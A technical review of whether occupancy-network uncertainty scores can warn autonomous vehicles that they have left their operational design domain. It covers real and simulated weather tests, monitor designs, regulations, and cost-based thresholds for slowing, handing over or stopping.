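K-Radar, a Korean driving dataset, contains real fog, sleet and snow. Goenawan, Paek and Kong (2026), in *RadarGSOcc*, used it to compare camera, LiDAR and radar networks. They trained their radar network only on scenes from normal weather, so fog and snow were new to it. But they could not compute mIoU in bad weather, because the labels come from LiDAR, which the weather also affects. Instead, they measured what share of voxels each network marked as filled:

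| Sensor | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Fog | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.5% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 18.9% |
| LiDAR | 29.8% | 14.3% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Radar | 26.5% | 24.5% | 26.1% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 15.3% |

In fog, the LiDAR network marks less than a third as many voxels as occupied as it does in normal weather. If most of the missing voxels contain walls, cars or road, the map shows free space where the sensor received no usable echo. The share of voxels that the camera network marks as occupied barely changes. The camera network may cope well with the weather, or it may predict a plausible street whatever the images contain, and the share of occupied voxels is not enough to tell which.

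A second measure compares the mix of classes in the predicted map with the usual mix in the same kind of environment:

divergence = Σ r × log(r / p)

Here r is a class's share in normal weather and p is its share in the prediction. If normal maps contain 60% road and 40% vegetation and the network predicts 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.10. The radar network's divergence was 0.05 in light snow and 0.10 in heavy snow. Across nine networks in normal weather, those with lower divergence tended to have higher mIoU (correlation −0.87). A monitor, however, has to compare one network's predictions across different weather, which this correlation does not test. Goenawan and colleagues point out that a network that always predicted the normal class shares, regardless of its input, would have a divergence of zero.

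Both measures are easy to compute while driving, so a vehicle could use them instead of an uncertainty score. A threshold of 20% filled voxels would separate the LiDAR network's average in normal conditions from its average in each of the five kinds of bad weather. But individual frames vary more than averages, and an open motorway may also have few filled voxels. Goenawan and colleagues caution that their bad-weather drives differ from the normal ones in location and time of day, so differences in the scene may explain part of each change. They did not test the networks' confidence.

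Each of these tests lacks something that a test of an uncertainty flag needs:

| Test | Real conditions | New to the network | True labels | Uncertainty measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OccStress | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| nuScenes rain and night | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| K-Radar fog and snow | Yes | Yes, for the radar network | No | No |
| OCCUQ's corrupted frames | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

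### New places

OccStress also includes a move to real new places, although only for forecasting. A forecaster takes a few past occupancy maps and predicts the next ones. Zheng and colleagues trained five forecasters on nuScenes and ran them on Waymo's dataset, which comes from other cities and other sensors, without retraining. When the forecasters received true maps as input, the move made little difference:

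| Forecaster | mIoU on nuScenes | mIoU on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| OccWorld | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| DOME | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| COME | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| I²-World | 39.8% | 35.9% |
| GenieDrive | 42.6% | 40.0% |

Moving from nuScenes to Waymo lowered accuracy much more when the maps were predicted from cameras and LiDAR. GenieDrive's mIoU was 23.4% on nuScenes and 10.7% on Waymo, although the network that supplied the Waymo maps had been trained on Waymo data. New streets and traffic therefore seem to matter less than a change in the kind of errors in the forecaster's input. The scores are not fully comparable, because Waymo uses different classes, which the team had to translate. Kong and colleagues avoid comparing datasets because differences in labels and data collection get mixed up with the effect of the sensor. They instead remove beams and points from the original scans to imitate another LiDAR.

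### The case for a familiarity score

Feature density is the most promising way to flag unfamiliar conditions because engineers can fit it without examples of fog, snow or broken cameras. In the OCCUQ tests, it detected corrupted frames better than an ensemble did and separated heavy snow from clean frames almost completely. Snow also degrades camera networks more than any other simulated condition in OccStress. If this pattern held on real roads, the most dangerous conditions would be among the easiest to detect.

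Weather also lasts for minutes, so a monitor can combine evidence from many frames. A score that poorly separates familiar from unfamiliar conditions in single frames could still work when averaged over half a minute, provided its errors vary from frame to frame. Averaging does not help if one bridge or row of trees raises the score throughout that time.

Ordinary class probabilities are a weaker basis for detecting unfamiliar conditions. In a test much like the one by Mukhoti and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that a digit classifier assigned about 4,000 of 10,000 clothing pictures to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. With a temperature of 3 and a cut-off of 0.6, they removed much of the clothing and kept most of the digits, but they could see how the clothing scored when they picked these values. An engineer preparing a vehicle for unknown conditions has no examples of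 those conditions to help choose the values.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they check an alarm threshold for feature density. Cheng and colleagues conclude that designing a monitor depends heavily on having data from outside the operational domain.

### Unfamiliar inputs with high density

Density can also be high for a kind of input that hardly ever occurred in training. Suppose the 32 features of a familiar voxel follow a Gaussian distribution. The squared distance from the centre, scaled by the spread of the features, then averages 32. Density is highest at the centre, where the distance is zero, but only about 7 in 100,000 familiar voxels have a squared distance below 10, because at least a few of the 32 features almost always lie well away from their averages.

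Fog could plausibly move features towards that centre. It removes texture and contrast, so the features that normally respond to edges and details may end up near their average values. OCCUQ would then rate foggy voxels as more familiar than voxels from a clear day.

A two-sided test would catch this case by flagging squared distances below about 18 as well as those above about 49. The range in between would contain 95% of familiar voxels. The test has to use the scores of individual voxels or the spread of those scores, because the scene average may not change if fog pushes half of the voxels towards the centre and the other half away from it.

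Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that records which neurons in a layer are on for each training example and raises an alarm when a new input produces a pattern not seen in training. It does not assume a Gaussian distribution. No training example can trigger the alarm, but 32 neurons allow 4.3 billion patterns, so an ordinary new frame can easily produce one that the training data lack. Designers can set the monitor to accept patterns that differ from a recorded one by a few neurons, which reduces false alarms but also lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

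No choice of score removes this problem entirely. Any usable monitor has to accept most frames from ordinary driving, so it will also accept any frame from a new condition whose score falls in the accepted range. Engineers can rule this out for particular conditions by testing them, but ruling it out for all conditions requires some assumption about what the unfamiliar ones look like. Detection performance is also limited when some frames from the new condition look ordinary, as with the missing cameras in the OCCUQ tests. If 60% of the frames in light fog show only nearby objects and look normal, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of about 70%.

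### A change is not a failure

Even a perfect detector of change would often be a poor detector of failure. OccStress contains pairs of tests in which similar changes have very different effects:

| Change | Network | mIoU before | mIoU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy wet ground, LiDAR | SDGOcc | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| Heavy fog, LiDAR | SDGOcc | 51.6% | 12.1% |
| Snow on the camera images | EFFOcc (cameras and LiDAR) | 49.6% | 48.1% |
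| Snow on the camera images | ALOcc (cameras only) | 44.0% | 9.6% |
| Mirrored traffic | I²-World | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| Mirrored traffic | GenieDrive | 42.6% | 22.8% |

The wet-ground simulation removes LiDAR points from the road where the echo becomes too weak. Losing these points barely affects SDGOcc, perhaps because its cameras still show the road. Snow on the camera images hardly affects EFFOcc, which Zheng and colleagues tested on Waymo data, but its score drops to 32.6% when the cameras fail altogether.

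For the mirrored traffic, they swapped left and right in all maps to imitate a country that drives on the other side of the road. The change is the same for every forecaster, but GenieDrive loses almost half of its mIoU while I²-World loses less than two points. The traffic rule itself may not be the cause, because nuScenes comes from Boston and Singapore, so its training drives already include both right-hand and left-hand traffic.

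A detector can recognize a change in conditions perfectly and still barely predict failures. Suppose a network fails on 10 of 100 dry frames and 12 of 100 wet ones. A detector that scores every wet frame 1 and every dry frame 0 has an AUROC of 100% for wetness but only 53% for failures, which is close to chance. If the wet frames are replaced with foggy ones and the network fails on 80 of them, a detector that scores every foggy frame 1 has an AUROC of 85% for failures. The detector's value as a warning depends mostly on how much the change harms the network's performance, so results from heavy corruptions are weak evidence about mild ones.

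Postels and colleagues observed this divergence in image segmentation, where density was slightly worse than guessing at finding wrong pixels after a change in light and weather. A network that copes well with snow may make the snow harder to detect, because density cannot separate snowy streets from clear ones if the network has learned to give both the same features. In that case, though, an alarm would serve little purpose. Feature collapse is dangerous only when it removes information that mattered for the map.

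A change in conditions and a forecast failure can also happen at different times. I²-World's mIoU fell from 21.4% to 6.5% with heavy LiDAR fog in the current frame, but only to 20.5% when the fog was in earlier frames and the current frame was clear. The forecast recovers almost as soon as the input does, while a score averaged over the last half minute would stay high long afterwards. Averaging makes a weak score usable, but it would also delay the warning when fog begins.

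### What simulations leave out

Almost all the evidence that uncertainty responds to bad conditions, including OCCUQ's detection results and ReliOcc's weather tests, comes from simulated conditions. Such tests are useful because they change one thing and leave the true labels intact, but they omit much of what happens on a road.

Real fog affects cameras and LiDAR together, but Zheng and colleagues corrupt only one at a time, so a network that uses both always has one clean sensor. SDGOcc's 12.1% in heavy LiDAR fog was measured with clear camera images, and its result in real fog of that density could be worse. In real fog, drivers also slow down and switch on their lights, and water collects on the lenses.

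The severity levels are hard to relate to an ODD. The image fog in OccStress has a "thickness" of 2.0, 2.5 or 3.0, which are settings of an image filter. An engineer whose ODD requires 100 m of visibility cannot tell which level crosses that limit. A higher severity level also does not always reduce accuracy more. FusionOcc, another network that uses both sensors, has a higher mIoU in hard image snow (25.4%) than in moderate image snow (23.8%).

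Simulated errors can be too strong. Zheng and colleagues also damaged occupancy maps directly, for example by deleting filled regions, and found that errors made by real networks affected I²-World only 17 to 51% as much. They therefore treat the artificial damage as a stress test rather than as representative of normal operation.

Tests with simulated snow could overstate or understate how well a monitor detects real snow. An image filter adds the same kind of pattern to every frame, and an uncertainty score may respond to that pattern more readily than to real snowflakes. But real snow also covers the road, changes the shape of kerbs and dirties the sensors, which gives the score more changes to respond to. Only real drives with a recorded uncertainty score can show which effect is larger.

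### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would start with an occupancy network trained on a known set of drives, such as those recorded on dry days in one city. Before collecting any other data, the team would fix the uncertainty score, the alarm threshold and a written ODD with measurable limits, such as a minimum visibility of 100 m.

The team would then drive the same routes repeatedly on clear days, at night, and in real rain, fog and snow, measuring visibility with an instrument. Repeating the routes would separate the effects of weather from those of location, which changed together in the work by Goenawan and colleagues. Further drives would use another city, a different camera arrangement and deliberate faults, such as a dirty lens or a camera turned by two degrees. The test should also include harmless novelties, such as wet roads after rain and unusual but clearly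 visible vehicles.

The hardest part is labelling scenes recorded in fog. A LiDAR map made on a clear day could provide labels for the buildings, kerbs and road surface. Test vehicles and pedestrian dummies fitted with precise satellite receivers could provide labels for the moving objects.

The team would label each stretch of driving by whether its conditions were absent from training, whether the map contained a dangerous error, and whether the vehicle was outside the written ODD. A dangerous error could be an obstacle in the vehicle's path that the map misses within stopping distance, which is a more relevant criterion than a low mIoU. The team would compute the AUROC separately for each label. It would also report false alarms per hour and the time between the alarm and the first dangerous error.

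Feature density, entropy and ensemble disagreement would all have to improve on simpler signals, including a clock, a rain sensor and the share of filled voxels. If a rain sensor gives the same warning, the uncertainty score adds nothing in rain, however high its AUROC.

The team should count drives instead of frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Zheng and colleagues similarly compute the precision of their results from 150 scenes rather than from the 4,519 test samples in them. Even if a monitor gave a timely alarm in all of 60 independent foggy drives that led to a dangerous error, the true rate of missed alarms could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. The team should also train the network several times, since the two versions of STCOcc suggest that copies with equal accuracy on clean images can differ greatly in snow.

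A high AUROC for detecting dangerous errors in conditions not used in the design would be strong evidence for using an uncertainty flag. If the uncertainty score rose equally in fog and in a harmless new city, it would detect novelty, and the vehicle would need another way to judge whether the new conditions were dangerous. If the score stayed low in fog while obstacles disappeared from the occupancy map, it would be unsafe as the only warning, even with excellent results on simulated snow.

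## How do vehicles monitor their operational design domain, and how has that gone on the road?

An occupancy network's uncertainty may indicate that a vehicle has left its operational design domain (ODD), but most limits have better indicators. A map gives the type of road, a clock gives the time and a speedometer gives the speed. Limits that depend on detecting conditions around the vehicle, such as fog, floodwater or a closed lane, are harder to monitor. In the United States, such conditions have led to a federal investigation and several recalls.

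### Matching each limit to a check

Engineers can sort the limits in an ODD by what is able to check them:

| Limit | Usual check | How the check can fail | Could occupancy uncertainty help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted district or road type | Map and satellite position | The map is out of date or the position is wrong | No, streets on both sides of a boundary can look alike |
| Road or lane closure | Live traffic data, signs, cones | The closure is too recent for the data | Not if the road looks normal |
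| Rain, fog or snow | Weather service, rain sensor, cameras | The forecast covers a region, but the fog fills one valley | Possibly |
| Daylight | Clock, light sensor | A tunnel is dark at noon | Only weakly if the training data include night drives |
| Speed | Speedometer | The sensor is faulty | No |
| Working sensors | Self-tests | A camera with a dirty lens still delivers images | Possibly |
| No pedestrians | Perception | The network misses the pedestrian | Only if the network is unsure about the right voxels |

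Uncertainty can help detect conditions that degrade the images or LiDAR scans, such as glare, fog and dirt. It cannot reveal limits that don't appear in the sensor data, such as the edge of a permitted district or the closure of a road that looks open.

The simplest monitor checks each limit in the ODD specification against the latest measurement. Shakeri points out that a vehicle may be unable to measure everything in the specification. For example, a car without a smoke detector cannot check a limit on smoke. The specification may also omit an attribute. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, the system may then operate at any value of that attribute, so an ODD that omits standing water would allow the car to drive through a flood.

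Measurement errors matter most near a limit. Suppose the ODD requires 100 m of visibility, the sensor reads 105 m, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 m. If nothing else is known about the visibility, there is a 31% chance that the true visibility is below the limit. To reduce this chance to 5%, the monitor would have to require a reading of about 116 m, which would also shut the system down on many days when visibility is within the limit.

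The monitor also needs a rule for brief violations, which Shakeri leaves to future work. Spray from a lorry may cut visibility for a second. A monitor that waits five seconds before reacting will ignore the spray, but it will also let a car at 100 km/h drive 139 m into a fog bank.

### Fuzzy boundaries

A strict limit treats 99 m and 101 m of visibility as opposites. A fuzzy monitor instead computes how strongly the current conditions belong to a group. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learned such groups from data. They ran an object detector on street photographs labelled with the weather, type of scene and time of day, and added measurements of image quality such as brightness and contrast. Their algorithm formed ten groups, each around a typical example, and calculated membership as

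membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

Membership in a group is 1 at its typical example, 0.5 at a distance equal to the group's spread and 0.1 at three times that distance. Each group has a readable rule that predicts whether the detector will miss an object. The rules predicted misses for two groups, one of dark city streets on clear nights and the other of overcast city streets by day with a particular combination of brightness and contrast.

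Salvi and colleagues then wrote an ODD that permits the other eight groups and excludes these two. This reverses the usual order, because the detector's performance determines the ODD. It also makes "outside the ODD" and "likely to err" overlap more by design, but they are still far from identical, since the detector missed an object in roughly 40% of the test images from inside this ODD.

As a warning of those misses, the fuzzy monitor did badly. It caught about 4% of them, while random alarms caught about half at the price of false alarms on 24% of the images. A second test counted only hazardous misses, meaning those that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. All figures are shares of the test images:

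| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety without making the system much less available, but the table supports only the claim about availability. They attribute the lack of safety improvement to the small number of hazards left inside the ODD, and the test contained only about a dozen. But the fuzzy monitor caught none of them, and any monitor that hardly ever raises an alarm will keep the system available.

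They also assumed in their tests that a separate monitor already detects ODD exit. The fuzzy monitor was meant to find likely errors among images that had passed that check.

### Shrinking the domain after a fault

A vehicle can also leave its ODD because something on it breaks, even if the road stays the same. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the vehicle keep a copy of its ODD in software and change it to match what still works. The vehicle can then continue with reduced functions where a simpler design would stop.

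*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that Colwell published with co-workers. Health monitors report on the vehicle's components, and a manager uses these reports to work out the restricted domain. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside that domain, and a supervisor selects the driving mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

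Suppose a fault cuts a LiDAR's useful range from 100 m to 50 m. If the car needs one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop within 100 m from about 97 km/h, but within 50 m only from about 64 km/h. The manager could therefore lower the speed limit in the restricted ODD to 60 km/h. The car may then be outside its ODD at a speed that was permitted before the fault.

Occupancy uncertainty could serve as one of the health reports. If it stayed high behind the vehicle, for example, the manager might forbid lane changes. Such use would require evidence that the score reliably locates faults, but OCCUQ's weak result with one corrupted camera provides little.

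Nolte and colleagues object to treating monitoring purely as an extra layer around the driving software. They want the planner itself to account for the restrictions, so that it can choose a slower or simpler route before an emergency develops. Because such planning can take seconds, they would also keep a separate fallback for critical errors.

### Combining causes, conditions and uncertainty

A rule about conditions such as rain may be too weak on its own, and so may an uncertainty score. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines the two for a self-parking car. It starts from a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traces it back to possible causes such as fog, low sun, high speed or a wet road. These causes determine which conditions the ODD has to mention.

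The causes form a fault tree, in which an event requires either any one of its causes or all of them. If glare has a 0.1 probability of hiding a pedestrian and fog independently has a 0.2 probability, the probability that at least one does so is 0.28. If the failure required both, its probability would be 0.02. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that the vehicle can update from its observations. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulation data can refine them.

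The network also takes in Monte Carlo dropout as a measure of the detector's uncertainty, along with evidence about the training data and the tests. An invented example shows what the combination could add:

| Weather | Dropout passes | Chance that the detector works |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Agree | 99% |
| Dry | Disagree | 90% |
| Heavy rain | Agree | 95% |
| Heavy rain | Disagree | 60% |

Disagreement lowers the chance by 9 percentage points in dry weather and by 35 in heavy rain. A monitor that used only the rain sensor or only dropout would miss this interaction.

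Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance tried the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. A script changed the weather while the car computed its confidence from the weather, road type and speed. They report no detection rate, no false alarm rate and no comparison with dropout alone. The demonstration therefore shows that a car can compute such a score while driving, but not that the score is accurate.

Some of the ODD limits learned from simulated drives look wrong. At high speed in very heavy rain, one rule places the car inside its ODD when fog cuts visibility below about 2,600 m and outside it when the air is clearer. Two other rules contradict each other for the same car at 60 km/h. A learning algorithm can pick up such patterns by accident, so engineers would have to check every learned limit before a vehicle used it.

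Another weakness is that their measure of training data divides the number of relevant examples by the size of the whole dataset. Adding a thousand sunny images would therefore lower the score for fog, even though the number of foggy images would stay the same.

The final confidence value also combines how certain the detector is with whether the car is inside its ODD. A car inside its ODD with an uncertain detector could get the same value as a car outside it with a confident one. The network's intermediate outputs distinguish the two cases, so logging them would give engineers more information than the final value does.

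### Asking a vision-language model

Some limits depend on the meaning of what the camera sees, such as a sign that closes a road. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can look for such things without special training. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four of these models as "ODD sensors". The researchers collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, from types of road marking to hail, and counted how often a model named the main condition.

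GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how the request was worded. With all 232 conditions in one list, it found the right one in 40% of the images. Splitting the task among five "experts", for signs, markings, scenery, weather and conditions that could cause trouble, raised this to 59%. Adding instructions to reason step by step raised it to 73%. Asking first for the type of street and then only for conditions that fit it lowered accuracy to 22%, because a mistake about the street ruled out the correct condition.

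| Model | All conditions | Weather | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 77% | 67% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 32% | 57% |

The weather results come from only 120 images, so the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini amounts to about four images. Most of the images show clear examples in daylight, which probably makes the task easier than on the road. However, newer models have replaced all four models tested and may well do better.

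Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a vehicle to rely on the model alone, because a missed condition could let the system drive where it should not. They think the model is more useful for checking routes in advance, when people can correct its mistakes. The best method also requires a lot of computation, because it uses about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and submits the same image five times.

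False alarms are also a problem. On a second dataset with simpler roadside elements, GPT-4o found 92% of the elements, and 82% of its detections were correct. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its detections were correct. Ünal and colleagues warn that a false report of an ODD violation can trigger an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

Language models and occupancy uncertainty could complement each other. A language model can pick up the words "road closed", which an occupancy grid does not contain, and a change in occupancy uncertainty might reveal poor visibility that is missing from the language model's output. Nobody has yet published a test of the two together on the same drives.

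### What the rules require

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but they were not yet in force in early December. They consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) and draft UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of vehicles.

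The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to the treaty's member states on 30 July. It becomes law and enters into force six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. This fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety argument and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A manufacturer that used occupancy uncertainty in its ODD monitor would therefore have to justify it with evidence, and later with data from the road.

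Experts are still negotiating guidance on how to interpret the rules. A proposal in SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that after an ODD exit, a system must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not its design relies on a person to take over. Another proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, ties the ODD to a single feature of the driving system instead of the whole. A car on a motorway exit ramp could then leave the ODD of its motorway feature and enter the ODD of its city feature.

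*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding European Union rules for vehicles that drive without supervision in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in car parks. It lists reaching the ODD boundary among the situations that call for a control strategy, such as slowing down, getting help from a remote operator or making a manoeuvre that ends in a safe stop. Manufacturers must also explain how their design keeps the vehicle safe in conditions that would exceed the ODD.

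The regulation's definitions count fog, glare and missed detections as safety problems even when no component has failed, so a self-test that finds every camera working is not enough to show that the vehicle is safe. The definitions do not prescribe a particular kind of monitor.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. It added provisions for automated valet parking and removed limits on how many vehicles authorities could approve, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

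How much time a person gets to take over depends on the type of system. As issued in 2022, the EU regulation allows vehicles with both a manual and a fully automated mode to switch between them only at a standstill, so the vehicle has to stop by itself before a person can take over. UN Regulation 157 instead covers automated lane keeping, where a driver may have to take over in traffic.

When a moving car hands control to the driver, the kind of limit it is approaching matters as much as the legal minimum. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 m for every second the driver needs to take over. A map can show the end of a permitted motorway several kilometres ahead, which leaves minutes for a handover. If fog cuts visibility to 100 m, the car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds. A score that rises only once the images are bad would give a warning after most of the time for an orderly handover has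 passed.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires a level 3 system to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if the user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes to do so. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Supervised systems leave the driver responsible throughout, and United Nations rules for them allow for the possibility that a system may not detect some environmental conditions. The driver is then supposed to notice when the vehicle leaves its design limits, but may not know that the cameras capture less than a person can see.

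### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has examined this weakness in Tesla's driver-assistance system. Its engineering analysis EA26002 covers how the system behaves in glare, fog and airborne dust, including the software that detects degraded cameras. An engineering analysis is a stage of a defect investigation, so opening one does not establish a defect.

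A driver supervises Tesla's system, so a detector of degraded cameras is useful only if it warns the driver early enough to react. A degraded camera is harder to detect than a dead one because low sun may wash out only the part of the image that contains a pedestrian, and fog and dust can lower the contrast so gradually that no single frame looks abnormal next to the one before.

Goenawan and colleagues' results in real fog suggest that the finished occupancy map may not reveal the problem either. A direct check of the image, such as counting overexposed pixels, might detect glare sooner than any measure computed from the map.

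Tesla presented an occupancy network in 2022, but public records do not show whether occupancy uncertainty played any part in the system's warnings, so the investigation cannot be treated as a test of it. The case is evidence that detecting degraded cameras matters on real roads, but it does not show whether feature density or ensemble disagreement would have done better.

### Waymo's floods and closed lanes

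Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over, so the vehicle itself must detect when it reaches a limit of its operational design domain. The company's recalls in 2026 concerned flooded roads, freeway construction zones (recall 26E035) and, in November, closed freeway lanes. Public records do not show whether occupancy uncertainty played a part in these cases. Recalls document failures but not the times a monitor worked, so a success rate cannot be calculated from them.

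Water on the road is hard for an occupancy network to assess. The surface is flat and may look like wet asphalt, and the cameras cannot see the depth that makes it dangerous. On a grid with 0.5 m voxels, 30 cm of water fits inside a single voxel. LiDAR might help, because smooth water reflects many beams away from the sensor and leaves cells without a measurement. But a road wet from ordinary rain can do the same, so an alarm based on missing LiDAR returns could stop the vehicle on many safe streets. Flood warnings and a map of low-lying roads would supply information that the sensors lack.

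Construction zones contain more visible cues. In one published scene, OCCUQ's feature density marked cones and rare signs as unfamiliar, so uncertainty might indicate that the road has changed. But cones, barriers and construction vehicles are standard classes in nuScenes, so a well-trained network could label every cone correctly and with high confidence. The vehicle would still need a rule that a row of cones closes the lane behind them.

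A closed freeway lane is even harder to detect from an uncertainty score, because an empty lane looks much the same whether it is open or closed. A correct occupancy map shows the lane as free, drivable road, and a good network should assign low uncertainty to that prediction. To stay out, the vehicle has to interpret the signs and cones at the lane's entrance or receive notice of the closure from the road authority.

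## When should a confidence score make the vehicle slow, hand over or stop?

An occupancy network like SurroundOcc can supply 640,000 uncertainty scores about three times a second, but the vehicle can carry out only one action at a time. To turn the scores into an action, engineers have to summarise them, set a threshold for reacting and choose the reaction. A poor summary can hide a danger before any threshold is applied.

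### From 640,000 scores to one

Heidrich and colleagues average the scores over the whole scene. An engineer could instead average only along the planned path, or slide a block through the grid and keep the highest block average. Suppose that every voxel normally has an uncertainty of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unfamiliar object on the road raises 100 voxels to 0.9. The planned path is a corridor 30 m long, 2.5 m wide and 2 m high, and the block measures 2.5 by 2.5 by 2 m.

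| Summary | Voxels averaged | Ordinary frame | Frame with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene mean | 640,000 | 0.100 | 0.100125 |
| Mean along the path | 1,200 | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| Worst block | 100 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

The object barely changes the scene's mean uncertainty. A thin haze that raised every voxel's uncertainty by only 0.01 would change the mean 80 times as much.

The worst block reacts most strongly, but real frames are less uniform than this one. Many of the grid's 6,400 blocks lie behind parked vans or at the far edge of the map, where uncertainty is routinely high. If each block exceeds the threshold in one of every thousand ordinary frames, independently of the others, at least one block exceeds it in 99.8% of ordinary frames. If only the 12 blocks along the path are checked, the figure is 1.2%.

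*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes judging uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the vehicle's plan. Resolving doubt about a voxel behind a garden wall usually would not, which is another reason to give more weight to uncertainty along the planned path. The corridor around the path still has to include space from which others could enter the path, because a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers six voxels in two seconds. The planner also chooses the path from the same occupancy map, so it may steer towards a place where the network's prediction is wrong but its confidence is high.

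Tests on ordinary images support the concern about means. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of summarising pixel uncertainty in ten scenarios, including medical scans, crops and street scenes. In six of them, the mean was close to guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. It was competitive on street scenes, where a network trained on video game images labelled real ones and the change raised uncertainty across the picture. Fog might also raise uncertainty across an occupancy map, but a single unfamiliar object, such as a sofa, would not.

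Averaging pixel uncertainty within each predicted class, excluding the background, was among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar images. The best method for finding images the network had labelled badly was to average only the most uncertain pixels, using the same number of pixels as the network had assigned to the foreground. The right way to combine pixel uncertainties into one score therefore depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar input or likely errors.

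In an occupancy map, leaving out the background would mean ignoring empty voxels. That would remove most of the dilution, but an object missing from the map would then have no voxels to score. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) describes this problem in medical scans. When the network missed a structure entirely, there was no predicted region to average over, and the paper reports such cases separately as undetectable failures.

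Some summary scores can fall when a frame becomes more uncertain. If an engineer averages only the voxel uncertainty scores above 0.5, a frame with one voxel at 0.9 and the rest below 0.5 scores 0.9. If a second voxel then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the average falls to 0.75.

### What a wrong decision costs

Let p be the probability that the vehicle is outside its ODD, given the summary score. The vehicle should react when

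p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

C_miss is the extra harm to expect from carrying on outside the ODD, compared with reacting. C_false is the harm from reacting while still inside it. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the vehicle should react once p exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%.

An uncertainty score of 0.3 does not mean that p is 30%. To get p, engineers need to know how common that score is outside the ODD compared with inside, a quantity called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior odds:

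p / (1 − p) = (prior odds of being outside) × (likelihood ratio)

If the prior probability of being outside the domain is 1% and the costs are the same, the vehicle should react to scores that are at least five times as common outside the domain as inside it. If a weather service reports fog and the prior rises to 20%, the vehicle should react unless the score is five times as common inside. A model such as the Bayesian network of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance could supply this prior from the measured conditions.

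For a limit that can't be seen in the images, such as a district boundary, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score doesn't change the prior. The consequences also differ between kinds of exit. A robotaxi one block outside its district may be violating its permit without being any more likely to hit someone. To prevent collisions, engineers would have to replace p with the probability of a dangerous error, which requires different test data.

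With more than one possible reaction, the vehicle should choose the one with the lowest expected cost. Here are some invented costs:

| Response | Cost if inside the ODD | Cost if outside |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 10 | 300 |
| Stop | 100 | 150 |

The vehicle should then carry on while p is below 1.4%, slow down between 1.4% and 37.5%, and stop above that. If it could not slow down, it would have to stop at 10.5%. The option to slow down therefore allows the vehicle to react earlier and stop less often.

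### Why most alarms are wrong

OCCUQ's average FPR95 of 56.39% shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 frames are outside the ODD, and that the score separates them from the others as well as it separated corrupted frames from clean ones. The result depends on which class the figure treats as positive:

| Positive class | Outside frames flagged | Inside frames flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
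|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 95 of 100 | 5,583 of 9,900 | 1.7% |
| Clean | 44 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 8.1% |

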